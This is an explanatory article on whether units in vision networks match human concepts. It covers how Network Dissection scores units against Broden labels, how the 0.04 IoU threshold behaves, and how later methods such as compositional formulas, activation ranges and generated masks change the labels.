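# Do Units in Vision Networks Match Human Concepts? Broden Alignment Scores Compared with Linear Probes, Activation Maximisation and Concept Bottlenecks

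## What the methods ask of a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an answer about it, most often a class such as "beagle" or "kitchen". It does this through layers of simple computing elements called units. Nobody assigns the units their roles; training adjusts their weights until the network's answers are correct. Researchers have nonetheless found units that respond mainly to dogs, wheels or lamps, and they have developed several methods to find out how closely the inside of a network matches human concepts. In this research, a concept is a visual category that people have named and labelled, such as an object ("dog"), a part ("wheel"), a texture ("striped") or a colour ("red").

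Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed giving each unit an alignment score, which measures how well the image regions where the unit is highly active overlap with the regions that people have labelled with a concept. Researchers who use linear probes, activation maximisation or concept bottleneck models often reach different conclusions about the same networks. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers use these methods to answer different questions.

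### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

Most of the networks in this research are convolutional. A convolutional layer turns one stack of number grids into another. For a colour photograph, the first stack has three grids, which hold the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. To make one output grid, the layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel or filter, over the input. At every position it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that when there are several input grids, each has its own set of weights and the layer sums the results. A further step, the ReLU, usually replaces negative sums with zero.

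A 3 by 3 kernel might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. Over a patch of even grey, the products of weights and pixel values cancel and sum to 0. Over a patch that is black (0) in the left and middle columns and white (1) in the right, they sum to 3. The output grid therefore has high values along edges where the image changes from dark on the left to light on the right, and zeros almost everywhere else.

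A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, and the grid of values it produces for an image is its activation map. A unit applies the same weights at every position, so it responds to the same pattern wherever the pattern occurs, and high values on the map show where it occurred. In non-convolutional layers, a unit is a single neuron. Some papers use "filter" or "neuron" for a convolutional unit and "feature map" for its activation map.

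*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the sizes for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. The first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 values. The fifth, conv5, has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13, so it produces 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 numbers for a single photograph. The maps shrink partly because of pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling after conv5 reduces its maps to 6 by 6, and the result, called pool5, still has 256 units.

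The receptive field of a unit, at one position of its map, is the part of the image that can affect its value there. It grows with depth because each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before. Calculated from the architecture, the receptive field in AlexNet is 19 pixels wide for a pool1 unit and 195 pixels wide for a pool5 unit. Zhou and colleagues also measured these widths. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 locations in each image, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation changed. The measured width was 17.8 pixels in pool1, close to the calculated value, but averaged only 72 pixels in pool5, which gives about a seventh of the calculated area. Units deep in the network therefore respond to a much smaller region than the architecture allows. Their maps are still coarse, so anyone comparing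 a 13 by 13 grid with a region that people have outlined pixel by pixel must first enlarge the grid.

### Directions, bases and polysemantic units

At any one position in conv5, each of the 256 units has a value. One can treat these values as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls "activation space". A different position or image gives another point. With only two units, the space would be a plane, and a patch where the first unit has the value 3 and the second has the value 1 would be the point (3, 1).

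A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the point (3, 1) has the value 2 along the direction. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from a real network in which one unit responded to black-and-white images and another to mosaics. The image generated for the sum of the two units was a black-and-white mosaic.

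The basis is the set of axes used to write down the activations. The units are the network's own basis, but other bases describe the same points equally well. Turning both axes of the sheet of paper by 45 degrees gives the point (3, 1) the new coordinates (2.83, −1.41). No information is lost, since turning the axes back restores the old numbers. A layer of 256 units has infinitely many directions, so one can ask why the 256 that are units deserve special attention. Bau and colleagues tested whether they do by rotating a layer's axes at random and counting how many concepts still matched an axis.

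Some units respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call these units polysemantic in *Zoom In*. Their example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in the network GoogLeNet, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A unit can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. The same network has a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, and people count both views as one concept. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic therefore depends on what people group together as one concept.

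Why a network should form such units is less certain. In one layer of GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responded to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer had no equally clean car unit. Instead, the information about cars was spread over several units that mostly responded to dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves units, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs by the whole pattern of activation as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition makes it harder to study a network unit by unit. A concept may be present in a layer without having a unit of its own, and if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them corresponds to 25 possible connections between meanings.

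### The networks and the images they learn from

The same few networks come up repeatedly. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet, which has 60 million trained weights, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. VGG, from Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), is deeper, with 16 to 19 layers of weights and small 3-by-3 filters. *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), introduced a design codenamed Inception. GoogLeNet, which *Zoom In* calls InceptionV1, follows this design and has 22 layers. ResNet, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), has shortcut connections that add the input of a group of layers to its output, which let its designers train networks of up to 152 layers.

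Three designs are more recent. The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, instead of using the usual stack of convolutional layers. Each patch takes in information from the others through an operation called attention. A neuron has one value per patch, and these values can be laid out as a grid much like an activation map. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet changed step by step towards a transformer's design while remaining purely convolutional. CLIP differs mainly in its training. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), it learned from 400 million images paired with text, whereas the older networks learned from a fixed list of classes.

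Most of the classes come from two image collections. ImageNet centres on objects, and the version that Bau and colleagues used has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. Places centres on scenes such as kitchens and coasts. *Places* (2016) describes the full database as holding 10 million photographs in 476 categories. Networks usually learn from either Places205, a subset with 2.4 million images in 205 categories, or Places365, a subset with 1.6 million in 365.

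The choice of training images affects which images a network's layers respond to most strongly, mostly in the later layers. Zhou and colleagues trained the AlexNet architecture once on ImageNet and once on Places205, then showed both networks about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes. For each layer, they picked the 100 images with the highest average activation. In the early layer pool2, 55 of the 100 were object images for the ImageNet network and 47 for the Places network. In fc7, close to the output, the figures were 78 and 24.

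### Where the interest in single units came from

The same paper, presented at a conference in 2015, did much to draw attention to single units. A network trained on Places learns only from scene labels, without labels for objects such as lamps. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know what it had learned in order to tell the scenes apart. In one test they removed labelled objects from an image one at a time, always the one that mattered least to the network's classification, until the network got the scene wrong. For bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases.

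For each unit, paid workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the active regions. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six kinds, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. For roughly 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. Units in early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements, and more units in later layers responded to objects. In pool5 of the Places network, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a particular type of lamp.

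The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a scene category. This makes it unlikely that the workers were simply reading themes into noise. However, 115 of the 256 units in pool5 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues allowed that the network might also rely on textures or parts of objects. The workers also saw only the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, so a unit with lamps in all 60 may respond moderately to other things that they never saw.

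The earlier procedure needed people to look at every unit of every new network. Bau and colleagues replaced them with images in which the concepts were already labelled.

### Four questions about the same layer

The methods can give different results on whether a layer contains the concept "dog", even for an invented layer with only two units, A and B. On patches of dog, A has the value 5 and B has 0. Both units have the value 5 on patches of car and 0 on everything else.

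The alignment score measures how well a single unit marks the region of a concept. For example, a layer might have a unit A that is highly active on every dog and every car, and a unit B that marks cars perfectly and never marks dogs. If dogs and cars take up equal areas, unit A would be wrong about half of the area it marks as a dog detector. The layer therefore has a clean car unit but at best a poor dog unit. The score shows whether a network's distinctions correspond to single units, and Bau and colleagues were clear that it does not measure how well the network can tell things apart.

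A linear probe tests whether a concept can be read from all the units together. The researcher leaves the network as it is and trains a linear classifier on its activations. Here the classifier only has to find A − B, which is 5 on dogs and 0 on everything else, so it detects dogs without error. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of their ImageNet network, which had learned only object classes, and the classifier named the correct scene out of 205 for 40.8% of test images. The network trained on Places reached 50.0%. The ImageNet network's activations therefore contained a good deal of information about scenes, though the result does not show whether any single unit stood for a kitchen.

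Activation maximisation searches for the image that activates a unit most strongly. The researcher usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps that raise the unit's activation. The procedure needs no labelled concepts, but a person has to interpret the result. Its advantage over natural exemplars, the real images that activate a unit strongly, is that it can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear with the cause. For unit A, the image might show a dog, a car or some mixture, since all of them could activate the unit equally strongly. A researcher who generated only one image and got a dog would call A a dog unit.

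Concept bottleneck models address the more practical question of whether a network can be made to classify images through named concepts. The designer chooses a list of concepts instead of searching a finished network for them, trains the network to predict each one from the image, and has it compute the class from those predictions alone. For example, the network might have to recognise a zebra from "striped", "four legs" and "mane". In the invented layer, this would mean retraining until one unit was active on dogs and only on dogs. If that succeeded, the unit would exist because people supplied the labels for it, so it would not be evidence that a network trained only on classes would have formed one.

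## Scoring each unit against the Broden concepts

Scoring a unit against a concept requires images with the concept's region marked. Bau and colleagues wanted to cover colours and textures as well as objects and scenes, so they merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden. It contains 63,305 images, according to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge.

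### What Broden contains

The ADE dataset provides scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds parts such as the legs of a cat. OpenSurfaces provides materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset provides textures. For colour, a program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names, following earlier research on how people name colours.

| Category | Source | Average images per class | Classes |
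|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Automatic | 59,250 | 11 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Object | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues tested each unit on 1,197 concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the same method, repeats the table and also gives the total as 1,197. Neither paper explains the difference.

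Most object, part and material labels come with an outline of the pixels they apply to, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A unit that was active on the stove in every kitchen and nowhere else would be an excellent sign of a kitchen. It would still mark only a small part of each kitchen photograph, and the unmarked pixels would lower its score for the kitchen label.

The five collections used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues reduced every label to an English word, merged synonyms and dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A unit that responds to the legs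 of cats could therefore get any of these names, depending on which region it overlaps best.

### From activation maps to a label

The procedure runs every Broden image through the network, without training it further, and records each unit's activation map. For a unit in conv5 of AlexNet, whose map is 13 by 13, this gives about 10.7 million values across the dataset.

Next, each unit k gets its own threshold T, set so that only 0.5% of its activations a, taken over all positions in all images, exceed it (P(a > T) = 0.005). For the conv5 unit, about 53,500 activations exceed the threshold, which is less than one per image on average, but a unit that responds to trains will have most of them in photographs of trains. Separate thresholds make units with different ranges of activation comparable. They also mean that every unit marks about the same total area, whether it responds to something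 rare, something common or nothing in particular.

The program then enlarges the activation map to the resolution of the outlines by bilinear interpolation, which fills in gradual steps between neighbouring values. If two neighbouring values are 4 and 8, the point halfway between them gets 6, and with a threshold of 7 the marked region begins three quarters of the way from the first to the second. The program places each original value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, but Zhou and colleagues caution that the enlarged map may still be off by a few pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code from the same laboratory, gives slightly different results because it enlarges the maps with a different function.

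Every pixel at or above the threshold then becomes part of the unit's mask, and every other pixel does not. The alignment score compares this mask, M, with the region L that has the concept's label:

IoU = (sum over images of the area of M ∩ L) / (sum over images of the area of M ∪ L)

The numerator is the area the mask and the concept share, and the denominator is the area at least one of them covers. A score of 1 means they coincide everywhere. Because the formula adds up the areas across all images before dividing, a dog that fills the photograph counts for more than a small dog in the background.

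The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's own category. Photographs from the texture collection, for example, may have no object labels, so a dog unit that responded to a dog in one of them would be wrongly marked down. Leaving such images out avoids this, but the threshold and the score then come from different sets of images. A unit that marks 0.5% of Broden may mark a much larger or smaller share of the images used to score it.

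Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the highest-scoring one. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among its units' labels.

The two counts differ because several units can detect the same concept, as a results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, shows. In conv5 of an AlexNet after long training on Places205, 99 of the 256 units were detectors, but they covered only 61 concepts. Six detectors were labelled "tree", with scores between 0.04 and 0.06. The gap was much larger in conv4 very early in training, when 166 of the 384 units were detectors but covered only 20 concepts. At least 18 of these detectors were for grass, with scores up to 0.14, slightly above the 0.13 of the best grass unit in the long-trained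 conv5. These early units probably respond to green or to fine texture, which is enough for their activations to overlap with lawns, since a network is unlikely to have a concept of grass so soon.

The sample scripts that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published for drawing the charts count a unit's best label in each of the six categories if that label scores above 0.04. A unit with an object score of 0.06 and a texture score of 0.05 would therefore appear in both categories, although the rule in the paper gives it only the object label.

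### What a score of 0.04 amounts to

A unit can pass with low precision and recall, although neither paper calculates how low. Suppose a concept covers 2% of all positions in a set of images, the unit's mask covers 0.5%, and the two overlap on 0.1%. The union is 2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4%, so the IoU is 0.1/2.4 = 0.042 and the unit counts as a detector. Its precision, the share of the mask that lies on the concept, is 0.1/0.5 = 20%. Its recall, the share of the concept that the mask covers, is 0.1/2 = 5%.

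Four fifths of the area this "dog detector" marks would thus be something other than a dog, and it would miss 95% of the dog area. A mask placed at random would have 2% of its area on dogs, so the unit's share is still ten times what chance would give. The threshold of 0.04 can separate units related to a concept from units that aren't, but it doesn't show that a unit responds only to that concept.

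The formula also limits which concepts can pass at all, though the papers don't work this out. The overlap can't be larger than the mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept. If both fractions again refer to the same images, the IoU is at most the mask's 0.5% coverage divided by the concept's coverage. For a concept that covers 12.5% of positions, this maximum equals the 0.04 threshold, so a more common concept can't pass even if everything the unit marks belongs to it. The overlap also can't be larger than the concept, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of positions can't pass either.

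The table applies the same formula to concepts of different sizes, with a mask of 0.5% throughout.

| Concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision at an IoU of 0.04 | Recall at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |

A score of 0.04 is therefore easy to reach for rare concepts and very hard to reach for common ones. If a concept covers 0.1% of the image area, a unit passes when only a twentieth of its mask is correct, but if the concept covers 10%, four fifths of the mask must be correct.

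The limits apply best to colours, since every image has colour labels and the assumption about the images roughly holds. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and can score at most 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't be a unit's label. The colour units that Bau and colleagues chose as examples from AlexNet have the labels red, orange and yellow, which fits this limit if those colours are less common than average. For other categories the limits are only a guide. For example, a unit that marks 2% of the pixels in texture photographs but 0.5% across Broden can score up to four times the limit for a texture.

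The limits also help explain what happens when the 0.5% changes. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25% to 4%. The method found fewer objects with smaller masks, and larger masks gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but both were labelled "brown" at the looser settings. They concluded that a tight threshold reveals what a unit specifically responds to. That is plausible, but part of the change follows from the formula. If brown covered 15% of the pixels, its maximum score would be 0.03 with a mask of 0.5% and 0.27 with a mask of 4%, so the tight threshold rules out "brown" even for a unit that does respond to brown.

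Many units score well above the minimum. Among the examples from Bau and colleagues, a train unit in a ResNet scores highest, at 0.293. If its mask and the trains covered equal areas, that score would mean a precision and recall of about 45% each. Their best house unit in a VGG network scores only 0.070.

### Whether people accept the labels

A unit with a low score could still have a sensible label, so Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels. They used the AlexNet trained on Places205, for which people had already given descriptions in the 2014 study of scene networks.

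In the design Zhou and colleagues describe, three people wrote a short phrase for each unit. The researchers took the most common phrase or, if all three differed, the one whose writer was most confident. Other workers then judged whether this phrase was valid, and only units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable. For those units, workers saw a phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions. Phrases from people and from Network Dissection appeared in random order, and the workers didn't know which were which.

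| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase judged descriptive | Network Dissection label judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were worse than the human ones in every layer, though workers accepted a clear majority of them in conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to a lack of suitable colour and texture concepts in Broden. Their examples support this. One conv1 unit was labelled "veined" where people had written "green", and another, in the first layer of the ImageNet network, was labelled "sky" where people had written "blue". Later layers had similar disagreements, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that people described as horizontal lines and "chequered" for one they described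 as windows. The program can only assign names it has, so a unit often gets the name of an object that usually has the right colour or pattern.

Acceptance also varied with the kind of concept. In conv5, workers accepted 75% of the object labels and 86% of the scene labels, but only 39% of the texture labels. For the same texture units, they accepted 96% of the human phrases. These figures are rough, since there were only 23 texture units and 21 scene units. Still, the workers could evidently agree on descriptions of the texture units, and the automatic labels were often wrong.

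The 71% would be lower over all of conv5, because it leaves out the 62 units for which people had found no valid description. Showing workers only the 15 strongest images for each unit also raises the figure, while the alignment score covers everything above the unit's threshold. A unit with a precision of 20% could still have dogs in all 15 of those images.

The figure also isn't a success rate for detectors. The longer-trained version of this network had 99 detectors in conv5. If the tested network had a similar number, many of its 194 interpretable units had a best label that scored below 0.04. The workers may have accepted a higher share of the labels above 0.04, but the papers don't report results for those labels separately.

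### Layers, training and tasks

Because the score was automatic, Bau and colleagues could compare many networks. They published these results in 2017 and updated the method in 2020.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated conv1 and conv2, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in conv5. In the longer paper, 36 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 detected colours and 2 detected objects. In conv5, 12 of the 194 interpretable units detected colours and 114 detected objects. The same trend appeared in the 2014 study, in which people named the units without a list of concepts, so it doesn't depend on Broden's vocabulary.

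Detectors for Broden objects and parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through Places205. At an early stage, MIT CSAIL counted 88 detectors in conv5 but only 29 concepts, with at least ten units for grass and nine for sky. After 1.2 million steps, it counted 102 detectors and 64 concepts. The number of concepts had more than doubled, while the number of detectors had risen by only about a sixth. Some units switched from one object to another during training. Zhou and colleagues followed two that first matched roads, one of which later matched cars and the other aeroplanes.

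Units also changed when a trained network learned a new task. Zhou and colleagues took the AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365. In conv5, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept and 117 changed, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 of the changed units, in texture for 31, in colour for 18 and in type of object for only 13. Most of the changed units therefore still responded to things that looked like what they had detected before, a similarity that object names don't capture.

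The training task also affected the counts. Networks trained on Places generally had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects, so object detectors help to recognise it. They also tested ten self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as colouring grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. All ten networks used AlexNet or a similar architecture. They had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and their totals were well below those of the networks trained on ImageNet or Places. In the network trained to predict sound, MIT CSAIL counted 48 detectors for 21 concepts, and at least seven of those detectors were for the texture "banded".

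Bau and colleagues hypothesise that units come to represent the concepts that the task requires. The colouring network had almost no colour units, as expected, since it only sees grey images. The sound network had some units for cars and heads, and cars and people make sounds. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet to help write captions, which mention many objects, and it had many object detectors. These examples fit the hypothesis, but the explanations came after the results. The large number of texture detectors in self-supervised networks also depends on texture labels, which workers rejected more often than any other kind in conv5 of the Places network.

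Starting training from different random weights made little difference to the detector counts. Without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, raised accuracy to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, so that concepts no longer line up with single units. But batch normalisation can't be decisive on its own, since ResNet also uses it and had the highest number of unique detectors.

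### Networks of different widths

To compare architectures, Bau and colleagues scored the last convolutional layer of each network. They ranked ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and concluded that deeper architectures appear to allow more interpretable units. The ranking varies with the training set. Their chart places GoogLeNet ahead of VGG when both are trained on ImageNet. The longer paper added DenseNet, another deep design, between ResNet and VGG.

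These layers differ greatly in width, the number of units they contain. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, VGG's has 512, GoogLeNet's has 1,024 and ResNet's has 2,048. The count is not adjusted for width, so ResNet has eight times as many chances as AlexNet to match a concept. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba) gives the exact numbers for object detectors in four of the networks. The last column divides the number of unique detectors by the layer's width.

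| Network | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Unique detectors per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |

ResNet detects more kinds of object in total, but AlexNet detects more kinds per unit. A wide layer will run out of new concepts because there are only so many objects that the task requires and Broden can name, and this lowers its count per unit. The total has the opposite bias, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it might favour large networks. They also divided the counts for all categories by width, which put VGG first, but kept the total as their main measure because it better reflects the range of concepts in a layer.

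Width also had an effect within a single design. Bau and colleagues widened conv5 of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, removed the fully connected layers after it and used the average of each activation map directly for classification. After training on Places365, the network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Because the first change also altered the end of the network, the gain may not come from width alone. The result still casts doubt on depth as the explanation for the ranking, because ResNet is both the deepest and the widest of the four original architectures. VGG is the best evidence that width isn't the only factor, since it had more unique detectors than GoogLeNet on Places with half as many units.

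## Checking how far the labels depend on the concept set and the score

All these counts depend on the concepts in Broden and on the 0.5% threshold. A unit can score low even though people would easily recognise what it responds to. Broden may have no label for it, the unit may respond to a combination of labelled concepts, or the clearest pattern may lie in activations below the threshold. Researchers have since varied the concepts, threshold, masks and images, and the labels often change as a result.

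### Combining concepts

Suppose a unit marks ten kinds of sports field, each covering the same total area, and nothing else. Its IoU with any one kind is only 0.1, although it detects sports fields perfectly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore allows a label to be a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel of water or river that isn't blue. The paper uses the same unit masks and IoU score as Network Dissection.

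There are far too many formulas to score them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) puts a full search in this setting at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. This search can miss the best formula if its first parts score poorly on their own.

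They applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Unit 106's single-concept label, "bullring", was far too narrow and scored 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excluded football fields scored 0.17.

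Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by eye and judged 88 of them meaningful. For 50 of these, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. One of these had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and seemed to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The last 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept. The other 40 of the 128 units (31%) were polysemantic.

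Part of the rise in IoU comes from the search itself. The earlier detector has an overlap of 0.1% of the image area, a union of 2.4% and an IoU of 0.042. Suppose OR adds an unrelated concept that covers 0.2% of the image area, doesn't overlap the existing label and has a tenth of its area inside the mask. The overlap grows to 0.12% and the union to 2.58%, so the IoU rises to 0.047. At this IoU, adding any concept that is separate from the label and has more than about 4% of its area inside the mask improves the score. A search through 1,105 concepts will often find one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also caution that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. The formula for unit 106 is more convincing than its score, because the search repeatedly selected sports fields without any information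 about what the words mean.

### Activations below the threshold

Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas both describe only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues used k-means clustering to divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they made a mask of the pixels whose activations fall within it, then ran a beam search for the best formula of up to three concepts.

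The original search took about an hour per unit, so repeating it for every range would have been slow. La Rosa and colleagues estimated the highest IoU each formula could reach from the sizes and outlines of its concepts, and skipped formulas that couldn't have the highest score. This reduced the number of formulas scored per unit from about 39,700 to 129 on average, and the time to less than two minutes.

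The table gives their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18. For comparison, the top 0.5% of activations had a mean IoU of 0.05 with single concepts and 0.08 with formulas. "Default labels" are formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which the search also produces for untrained networks. The last column comes from a sample of 128 units.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Share of the mask on the label | Units with default labels |
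|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest scores and the least informative labels. Its scores can be high because the mask and the label both cover so much of each image. If a random mask covers 34% of the area and a label covers 54%, they share about 18% and together cover 70%, which gives an IoU of 0.26 by chance. A random mask covering 0.5% has an IoU of only 0.004 with a concept that covers 2%. Scores from different activation ranges are therefore not comparable, and a threshold of 0.04 would be meaningless for the lowest range.

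In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, 95% of the middle activation ranges, which contain the values near zero, were uninformative, compared with 5% of the lowest and highest ranges. Closeness to zero seems to make activations uninformative, while strongly negative values can carry a pattern of their own.

The intermediate ranges do show that a unit that looks like a clean detector at its highest activations can have other responses below them. La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activations often respond to general surroundings, such as buildings or sky, and higher ones to more specific objects. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings, while another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When they counted a unit as polysemantic if its labels were unrelated across ranges, the share rose from the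 31% that Mu and Andreas had reported to about 85%. Whether labels are related is again a judgement by eye, and default labels at low activations may inflate the share.

### Labels without human masks

CLIP-Dissect, a method by Oikarinen and Weng, labels units without pixel masks. It uses CLIP, which can measure how well a word fits an image. The method compares candidate words with the images that activate a unit most strongly and chooses the word that best matches the unit's activations. The candidates can be any list of words, and the images need no labels. But the method treats each image as a whole, so if a unit's strongest images all show dogs on grass, the word "dog" may fit them well even if the unit is active on the grass.

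La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, kept the masks but generated them with an open-vocabulary segmentation model. The user supplies a list of concepts, which can include ones the model had no training labels for, and the model assigns one of them to each pixel. The search for formulas then proceeds as before, with five activation ranges. They compared the generated masks with human ones on the ADE20K images, for 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

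| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, generated masks | Labels in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The average scores are close in every range, but in the highest range almost half of the labels differ. Two procedures can therefore score equally well and still give many units different labels. Some of the differences are minor, such as a unit labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with generated ones. Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, neither list had a word for the pattern the images shared.

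La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5. Labels from human masks and labels from generated masks both averaged 3.53 for whether the concepts appeared in the marked regions. Labels from generated masks scored slightly higher for whether the concepts were at the right level of detail, at 3.19 against 2.98. Human masks thus had no clear advantage, although the generated masks used the concept names that people had chosen for ADE20K.

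### Changing the probe images

The probe images a researcher uses to label a network's units need not resemble the images the network was trained on, and this can lead to strange labels. La Rosa and Gilpin took a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species and probed it with ADE20K, which consists mostly of rooms, streets and landscapes. In the highest activation range, the best-aligned concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The pool table score is higher than the 0.293 of the train unit from Bau and colleagues.

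The overlap with pool tables is real, but it is hard to see how pool tables could explain what the unit does for birds. It may respond to a colour or shape that some birds and pool tables share. When La Rosa and Gilpin used bird photographs and a suitable list of concepts instead, the mean IoU in the highest range rose from 0.052 to 0.077, and people's ratings of the concepts' relevance to the task rose from 1.51 to 4.30. Because both the images and the concepts changed, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

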